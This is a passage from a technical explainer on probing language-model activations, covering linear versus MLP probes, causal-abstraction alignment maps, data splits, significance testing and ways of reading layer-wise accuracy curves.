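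Jiang then fine-tuned three pretrained language models on bracket depth and ablated the probe's direction at every layer. The losses are again shares of above-chance accuracy:

| Model | Best layer for the probe | Loss at that layer | Layer with the largest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 19% | 7 | 30% |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 4% | 9 | 21% |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 1% | 19 | 46% |

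In each model, the damage peaked at an earlier layer than probe accuracy did. The largest losses varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of about 20 points. On the other two tasks, both peaks in Pythia-160M were at layer 11, though the losses there were under 4%.

These curves come from ablating one direction, so they measure how easily a disturbance at each layer upsets the model, not how much the model needs the information there. Jiang says this and adds that even removing the information completely would not locate the computation. Running the better test at every layer would take a lot of compute. For the pretrained models, removing 256 directions at one layer reduced the probe to chance in only 4 of 16 cases.

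### When any algorithm fits any network

Some researchers use interventions to test a whole algorithm instead of one quantity, an approach that belongs to a framework called causal abstraction. They propose intermediate variables that the network might compute, look for each one in the activations, and swap its value between two inputs. If the network implements the algorithm, its output should match the algorithm's output after the same swap. The share of cases in which the outputs match is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

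The variables may not sit in separate neurons, so a trained function, the alignment map, first rearranges the activations into coordinates that separate them. The researcher swaps some of the coordinates and maps the result back. Most work uses linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task fits any network perfectly under five conditions:

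1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions suggest why this works. Because every input produces different activations, a powerful enough map can identify the input from them and compute any variable the algorithm uses. After a swap, it can pick an activation vector that leads to the required output. The map itself performs the computation that the researcher wants to attribute to the network, as an MLP probe can.

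Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps in practice. One three-layer network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal, that is, whether (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). With linear maps, the intermediate comparisons fitted well at first but much worse at the third layer, which seems to show where the network holds them. With nonlinear maps, the fit was nearly perfect at every layer, so it no longer indicated a location. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still reached over 80%.

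Experiments with Pythia language models gave a stronger result. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is *Juana*. The proposed algorithm has a single variable, the order in which the names occur. Nonlinear maps fitted this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights at every size tested. These models can't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and the experiments are separate evidence that a flexible map can fit an algorithm to a model that doesn't implement it.

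The fit of the linear maps depended much more on training. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map fitted this model almost perfectly at every step, including before training. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify taking this as support for linear representations, though they find it tempting. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may learn part of the task.

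One objection is that the proof describes extreme overfitting, because it shows that a perfect map exists but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues accept this, but reply that their trained maps work on unseen test examples. However, the maps failed when the test sentences used names that had not occurred in training. A map can evidently pass an ordinary held-out test by learning how a network encodes particular names, so a test with new names is a better way to tell whether the network implements the algorithm or the map supplies it.

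*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this problem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, if implementation is defined loosely enough, physical systems implement computations trivially. A common response was to place stricter causal requirements on the mapping between system and computation. The paper also considers requiring an independent account of what an internal state represents, beyond its causal role.

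## How to run the comparison and read the two curves

Many misleading probe results come from choices researchers make before training any probes, such as how to label the target or which token to record. It helps to make these choices in a fixed order, starting with the target.

### Choosing the target

A researcher can often label the same quantity in several ways, and a linear probe may succeed with only one of them. In Othello-GPT, for example, linear probes work well when the pieces are labeled "mine" and "yours" but not when they are labeled "black" and "white". If the quantity is a number, it is worth training both a regression and a classifier with one weight vector per value. The researcher should list the labelings to try before looking at test results, because one out of twenty may do well by luck.

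The target should also be something that can't be read from any single word. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, trained linear probes on Google's 26-layer Gemma 3 1B to tell positive adjectives from negative ones. At layer 0, the token embeddings before any block has run, the probe got all 48 test sentences right. None of the test adjectives had appeared in training, but adjectives with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so a probe trained on *wonderful* will probably classify *glorious* correctly too.

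Leung then changed the target to sentiment after negation, so that "not terrible" counts as positive. This target is an XOR of the adjective's polarity and the presence of *not*. The linear probes' accuracy was 50% at layer 0, then 59%, 64%, 56%, 73%, 88%, 97% and 98% at layers 1 to 7, and 100% at layer 8. The rise shows over which layers the combination becomes linearly readable. Leung didn't train MLP probes, but one could probably have combined the two words itself at layer 0, which makes this a good target for comparing the two kinds of probe.

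### Recording before and after attention

A layer sweep usually records the residual stream once per layer. Recording it before the attention block, after the attention block and after the MLP block helps to separate information copied from other tokens from information the model transforms in place. If accuracy rises across the attention block, the quantity may have been computed at another token and copied over. A rise across the MLP block can't come from copying, because that block works only on the vector at its own position. The clearest sign of a computation is that the linear probe's accuracy rises across an MLP block while the MLP probe's accuracy, already high, stays level.

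The vector after one layer's MLP block is also the vector before the next layer's attention block. A 32-layer model therefore has 65 recording points and needs 130 probes. Some models, including Pythia, run both blocks in parallel on the same input, so there is no recording point between them and the researcher has to probe each block's output separately.

When the rise comes at an attention block, the next step is to probe the positions that block read from. If those positions already held the product at an earlier layer, attention copied it. If they held only the two digits, attention may have helped combine them, since its output depends on where it attends as well as what it copies.

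The choice of token can matter more than the choice of layer. Dimofte and colleagues probed GPT-OSS-20B at positions where it seemed most likely to write a direction word, and at random positions. Accuracy was 12 to 16 points higher at the selected positions at every layer, but varied by only 2 or 3 points between layers 11 and 20. A linear probe they trained on sentence-ending punctuation scored 58% on that punctuation but 41% on a random token from each sentence.

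### Splitting the data

Researchers can group the data by whatever a probe could memorise and keep each group on one side of the split, so that near-copies of an example don't appear on both sides. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of when a model's written reasoning affects its answer, split its examples this way, grouping them by the question they came from.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested whether probes could tell morally good sentences from bad ones in pairs that differ by a word or two, such as a judge taking a gift to free an *innocent* or a *guilty* prisoner. Both sentences in a pair stayed on the same side of the train/test split. In a stricter test, the probe was trained on three kinds of sentence and classified a fourth, which shared almost no contrasting words with them. Its accuracy was 84.8%, compared with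 85.8% under the ordinary split, while a classifier that used only word counts reached 59.8%.

In the calculator example, 7 × 8 and 8 × 7 should go in the same set, either training or test. Holding out every problem that contains a 7 would be too strict, because the MLP probe would be tested on a digit that was missing from its training data. A split that is too loose, such as one that separates 7 × 8 from 8 × 7, can create a probe gap by itself, because it tends to help the MLP probe more than the linear probe, which has less capacity to memorise.

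### Tuning each probe at each layer

Activations tend to grow with depth. In OLMo-2 1B, a 16-layer language model, Reblitz-Richardson measured a typical size of about 0.13 in early layers and 1.0 in late ones. Probe training often includes a penalty on the squares of the weights. If activations are one eighth as large, a probe needs weights eight times as large to produce the same scores, which makes the penalty 64 times as large. Using the same penalty setting for every layer can therefore lower accuracy in the early layers and make a curve that would otherwise be flat rise with depth.

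Dimofte and colleagues standardised the activations at each layer by subtracting each activation's average and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training data. Layers can still differ in other ways, so it is safer to choose the penalty, learning rate and stopping point separately for every probe at every layer, using validation data kept separate from the final test data.

Compressing the activations before training the probes can also distort the comparison. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reduced 10,752 activations per example to 128 combinations of them, which kept 52.7% of the variance at layer 22. Neither probe can find a quantity that lies in the discarded directions, and the share of variance discarded may change with depth.

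### Layer 0 and random weights

Both probes should also run on layer 0 and on a copy of the network with random weights, alongside a control task and a floor. The sweeps by Dimofte and colleagues start at layer 3, where the linear probe for GPT-OSS-20B's next move already scores 0.696. Without a layer 0 result, we can't tell how much of that score comes from the word at the probed position.

The score on random weights can vary widely with the target. Part 1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) trained transformers on strings from made-up grammars, then used linear probes to predict which phrase each symbol belongs to at five levels of the grammar. For one grammar, the probes scored between 47% and 93% on an untrained network, depending on the level, and at least 98% on the trained one. A score of 95% would therefore be strong evidence of learning at the level where the untrained network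 scored 47%, but very weak evidence where it scored 93%.

### Fixing the onset threshold

A researcher who sets the threshold after seeing the curves can choose which layer counts as the onset. In Leung's negation experiment, the onset is layer 2 with a threshold of 60%, layer 4 with 70% and layer 6 with 90%. Accuracy falls back to 56% at layer 3, so the onset at layer 2 isn't stable. Requiring two or three consecutive layers above the threshold prevents a brief rise like this from counting as the onset.

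Besides the floor, the threshold has to exceed the score on random weights by more than the sampling error. Reblitz-Richardson defined the onset layer as the first with 60% accuracy on a two-way task. On sentence pairs that differ in one morally loaded word, such as *betrayed* and *greeted*, a classifier using only word counts scored 86%, and probes on the untrained model averaged 58.6%. The harder dataset had 40 test pairs, or 80 sentences. Guessing on 80 sentences scores between 39% and 61% about 95% of the time, so passing 60% on that dataset is weak evidence that a layer encodes the distinction.

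### How large a difference counts

Suppose a probe gets 216 of 240 test items right, an accuracy of 90%. The usual 95% interval extends on either side by

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 240) = 0.038

or 3.8 points, so it runs from about 86% to 94%. Narrowing it to one point either way would take about 3,500 items. Leung's scores of 97% and 98%, on 64 test sentences, differ by a single sentence.

Comparing two such intervals is too crude for adjacent layers, because both probes are tested on the same items and tend to fail on the same hard ones. A paired test, such as McNemar's, uses only the items on which the two probes disagree. Suppose the probe at layer 11 gets 222 items right, six more than the probe at layer 10, which raises accuracy by 2.5 points. If it corrected six of the layer 10 probe's mistakes and made no new ones, two equally good probes would produce a split at least this uneven about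 3% of the time. If it corrected ten and made four new ones, they would do so about 18% of the time. The same test also works for comparing the linear and MLP probes at a single layer.

These calculations assume that the items are independent. Dimofte and colleagues tested their probes for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 3,120 token positions, but these came from only 52 chains of reasoning. One task was to predict whether the goal lay to the agent's left or right, which doesn't change within a chain. Only 40 chains were usable for this task, and the goal was on the left in 9 of them. If each chain counts as one item, an accuracy of 80% has an interval of at least 12 points either way. Resampling whole chains gives a more accurate interval than resampling tokens.

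Repeating the training with new random seeds measures a different kind of noise. In the same study, the seeds changed only the probe's starting weights and the order of its training data, and the standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.014 for Qwen. When Reblitz-Richardson also varied the split while following the harder moral probe through the model's training, average accuracy passed 70% at step 4,000 with two splits and at step 7,000 with the other two. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend checking results across both seeds and splits.

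Picking the best layer also biases its reported accuracy upward. If 32 layers all had a true accuracy of 90% and their probes made independent errors on 240 items, the best would score about 94%. Real probes share many errors, which makes the bias smaller. Choosing the layer on validation data and reporting its test accuracy removes the bias.

### Reading the curves

| Pattern | Reading it allows | Rival explanation | Next test |
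|---|---|---|---|
| MLP high from layer 0, linear rising later | The input holds the ingredients, and the layers at the rise make the result linearly readable | Features interact and make the result readable, though the model has no use for it | Run both probes on random weights, then patch around the rise |
| Both rising together | The information reaches this position, or becomes easier to extract, at these layers | Attention copies a finished result from another position | Compare before and after attention, and probe the source positions |
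| Both high from layer 0 | The target is readable from the input, and the curves give no location | Training and test data contain near-copies | Tighten the split, then choose a target that no single word reveals |
| Linear low throughout, MLP high | The activations predict the target, but not in a form this linear probe can read | The MLP probe computes the target, or the labels don't suit the model's encoding | Relabel, and try a classifier or a quadratic probe |
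| Linear falling late | The target becomes harder to read at this position | Word identity fades, while what the model added from context remains | Use conditional probing with layer 0 as the baseline |
| MLP below linear | None about the model, because the MLP probe overfitted or trained badly | The test set is small and the difference is chance | Run a paired test, retune the MLP probe and add data |

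The linear curve can also stay low because of how the probe's inputs specify what to predict. Dimofte and colleagues trained probes to predict what a given cell of the maze contained, with the cell's row and column as two extra inputs. On GPT-OSS-20B, the linear probe scored 0.29 and the MLP probe 0.44, with chance at 0.25. A linear probe can use the coordinates to shift its output, but not to select which activations to read, so it would have failed even if the model had stored each cell in its own direction. Training a separate linear probe for each cell, as researchers did for Othello, avoids this problem.

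Real curves don't always match a single row. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, the MLP probe scored about 7 points higher than the linear probe across the layers of a 42-layer model on a three-class task. A constant gap doesn't show where the network computes the quantity, because the MLP probe can make the same contribution at any depth.

Qwen's curves for the next move look more like the calculator's, with a probe gap of 2 points at layer 3, 13 points at layer 26 and 4 points at layer 38. But as in CLIP, the gap narrows because the MLP probe gets worse. Between layers 27 and 38, the MLP probe falls from 0.626 to 0.542, while the linear probe barely changes, from 0.506 to 0.499. The narrowing therefore isn't a sign that the last layers compute the move.

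### When both curves reach the ceiling

Once both probes score near 100%, accuracy can't show further change. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) probed transformers for the hidden symbols in tree-structured data, and accuracy levelled off by the middle layer. To follow the computation across depth, the study tracked improvements in the probes' loss, which can keep falling after every answer is right. But when the classes separate perfectly, a logistic probe's training loss can approach zero just because its weights grow. Losses are therefore comparable across layers only with standardised activations and a well-chosen weight penalty.

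Reblitz-Richardson instead added random noise to the test activations and recorded the smallest tested noise level at which the probe's accuracy dropped below 60%. Probes for single morally loaded words averaged about 95% accuracy from training step 4,000 onwards, but their noise tolerance kept changing. By step 36,000, probes on late layers tolerated about seven times as much noise as those on early layers.

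Most of that difference came from the growth in activation size. After rescaling, late layers tolerated only about twice as much noise as early ones, and the average tolerance hardly changed after step 4,000. The remaining factor of two may come from differences in how the activations spread across directions, which rescaling doesn't equalise. Noise tolerance was more useful for comparing versions of the model at the same layer. Three versions fine-tuned on different texts had peak accuracies of 74% to 75% but different noise tolerances, although the interval for one of these differences only just excluded zero after a correction for scale. A harder target is likely to be more useful than a noise test for locating a computation.

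### Quantities that stay in the residual stream

A quantity can remain readable for dozens of layers after a block has written it. Neighbouring layers are often so similar that *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), which trained large MLP probes on language models, used only every second layer. This saves computation, but finding the layer where a quantity first becomes readable requires the skipped layers too. Once the curve is high and flat, it doesn't show whether later layers refine, read or ignore the quantity.

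Probing each block's output before it joins the stream can help show whether a layer computed the product or just passed it on. If the product is readable before layer 20, but a probe can't read it from the output of either block in layer 20, then that layer probably just passed it on. Finding the product in a block's output is less conclusive, because a block can copy a product that is already in the stream.

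At the onset layer, this test can miss the block that computed the quantity. In the two-bit example, the new activation was only the AND, and no probe could have read the XOR from the AND alone.

### Information spread over layers or positions

Some quantities may not be linearly readable at any single layer. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can keep a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state, and update it after every symbol. Shai and colleagues calculated the correct belief state for every input and used linear regression to predict it from the activations.

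For a process with three hidden states, the regression worked at the last layer. For a process that emits two random bits and then their XOR, the regression failed at each layer separately but succeeded when the researchers joined the activations from all layers into one vector.

They point out that different belief states can predict the same next symbol. For example, suppose a simpler process repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, and an observer starts watching at a random point. After seeing 0 then 1, the observer knows that the random bit comes next. After seeing 1 then 0, the observer can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next. Both beliefs give 0 and 1 equal probability. The last layer only has to predict the next symbol, so the network can lose the distinction between these beliefs before that layer. This explains the failure at the last layer better than the failure at every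 earlier layer.

Joining the layers also makes the probe more powerful. Later layers are nonlinear functions of earlier ones, so a linear probe on all of them resembles an MLP probe whose hidden units come from the network itself. But the regression error fell as the network's predictions improved, which suggests that training produced the pattern. The distances between the recovered belief states also matched the true distances much better (R² of 0.95) than they matched differences in next-symbol predictions (0.31). Running the joined probe on a network with random weights, and an MLP probe on each layer, would help to show whether the information is spread across layers or encoded nonlinearly.

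Bau Lab suggests combining layers when patching changes the output but a linear probe finds nothing. A probe can also combine token positions. A linear probe on every position of a 300-token string would have 230,400 inputs, so the grammar study in *Physics of Language Models* used a smaller probe. It applies the same few linear functions at every position and adds up the results, using weights that depend on the positions but not the text, so the probe stays linear. It needs the other positions because a left-to-right model often has too little information at a phrase's first symbol to determine which phrase has begun. At the end of a phrase, the activations there and at the neighbouring positions were enough.

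### Nearly-linear probes

In another part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) use a probe that falls between linear and MLP probes. They freeze the network, put a linear classifier on its last hidden layer and train a small correction to the token embeddings. The correction has rank 2, so it shifts every token's embedding within one shared plane, using two learned numbers per token. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 768-dimensional embeddings, that adds about 102,000 weights. The correction adapts the input to the probing task, and the frozen network supplies the nonlinear steps.

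One study probed models that had memorised biographies of 100,000 invented people. In the first model, trained on one biography per person with the facts in a fixed order, the probe for a person's employer scored about 2% until the token just before the employer's name, where it jumped to nearly 100%. In the second model, trained on five reworded and reshuffled biographies per person, the probe scored nearly 100% before the text had given any fact except the person's name. The second model could also use what it had memorised. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, it correctly answered 96.6% of questions about the other half, compared with 9.7% for the first model. Training small changes to the network along with the probe didn't significantly raise the low probe scores, which strengthens the case that the first model hadn't linked the facts to the person's name.

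This probe is poorly suited to a layer sweep. It has two free numbers per token, which let it memorise much about individual words, so it needs a control task or a random network for comparison. The correction also changes the activations at every layer above the embeddings. If a researcher moved the classifier to a deeper layer, the correction would pass through more nonlinear steps before reaching it. The probe would therefore gain power with depth, and its curve could rise for that reason alone. The probe is better suited to finding the token position at which a fact becomes available.

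*Physics of Language Models* (2024), a later part on school mathematics, adapts the method to questions about particular quantities, such as whether a quantity is needed to reach the answer. The researchers cut the problem off at the point of interest, append a description of the quantity and probe at the end of that description, with a rank-8 correction. The probes did better on the trained model than on a random network, and the researchers conclude that the model has determined which quantities it needs before it starts writing the solution. But the frozen model also processes the description, so its layers could work out the answer then. Comparing it with a random network doesn't rule this out, because the random network lacks the trained layers that would do the work. The probe's mistakes are better evidence that it detects information the model uses. When the model went on to compute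 a quantity it didn't need, the probe had correctly classified that quantity as unnecessary in only 17% to 49% of cases.
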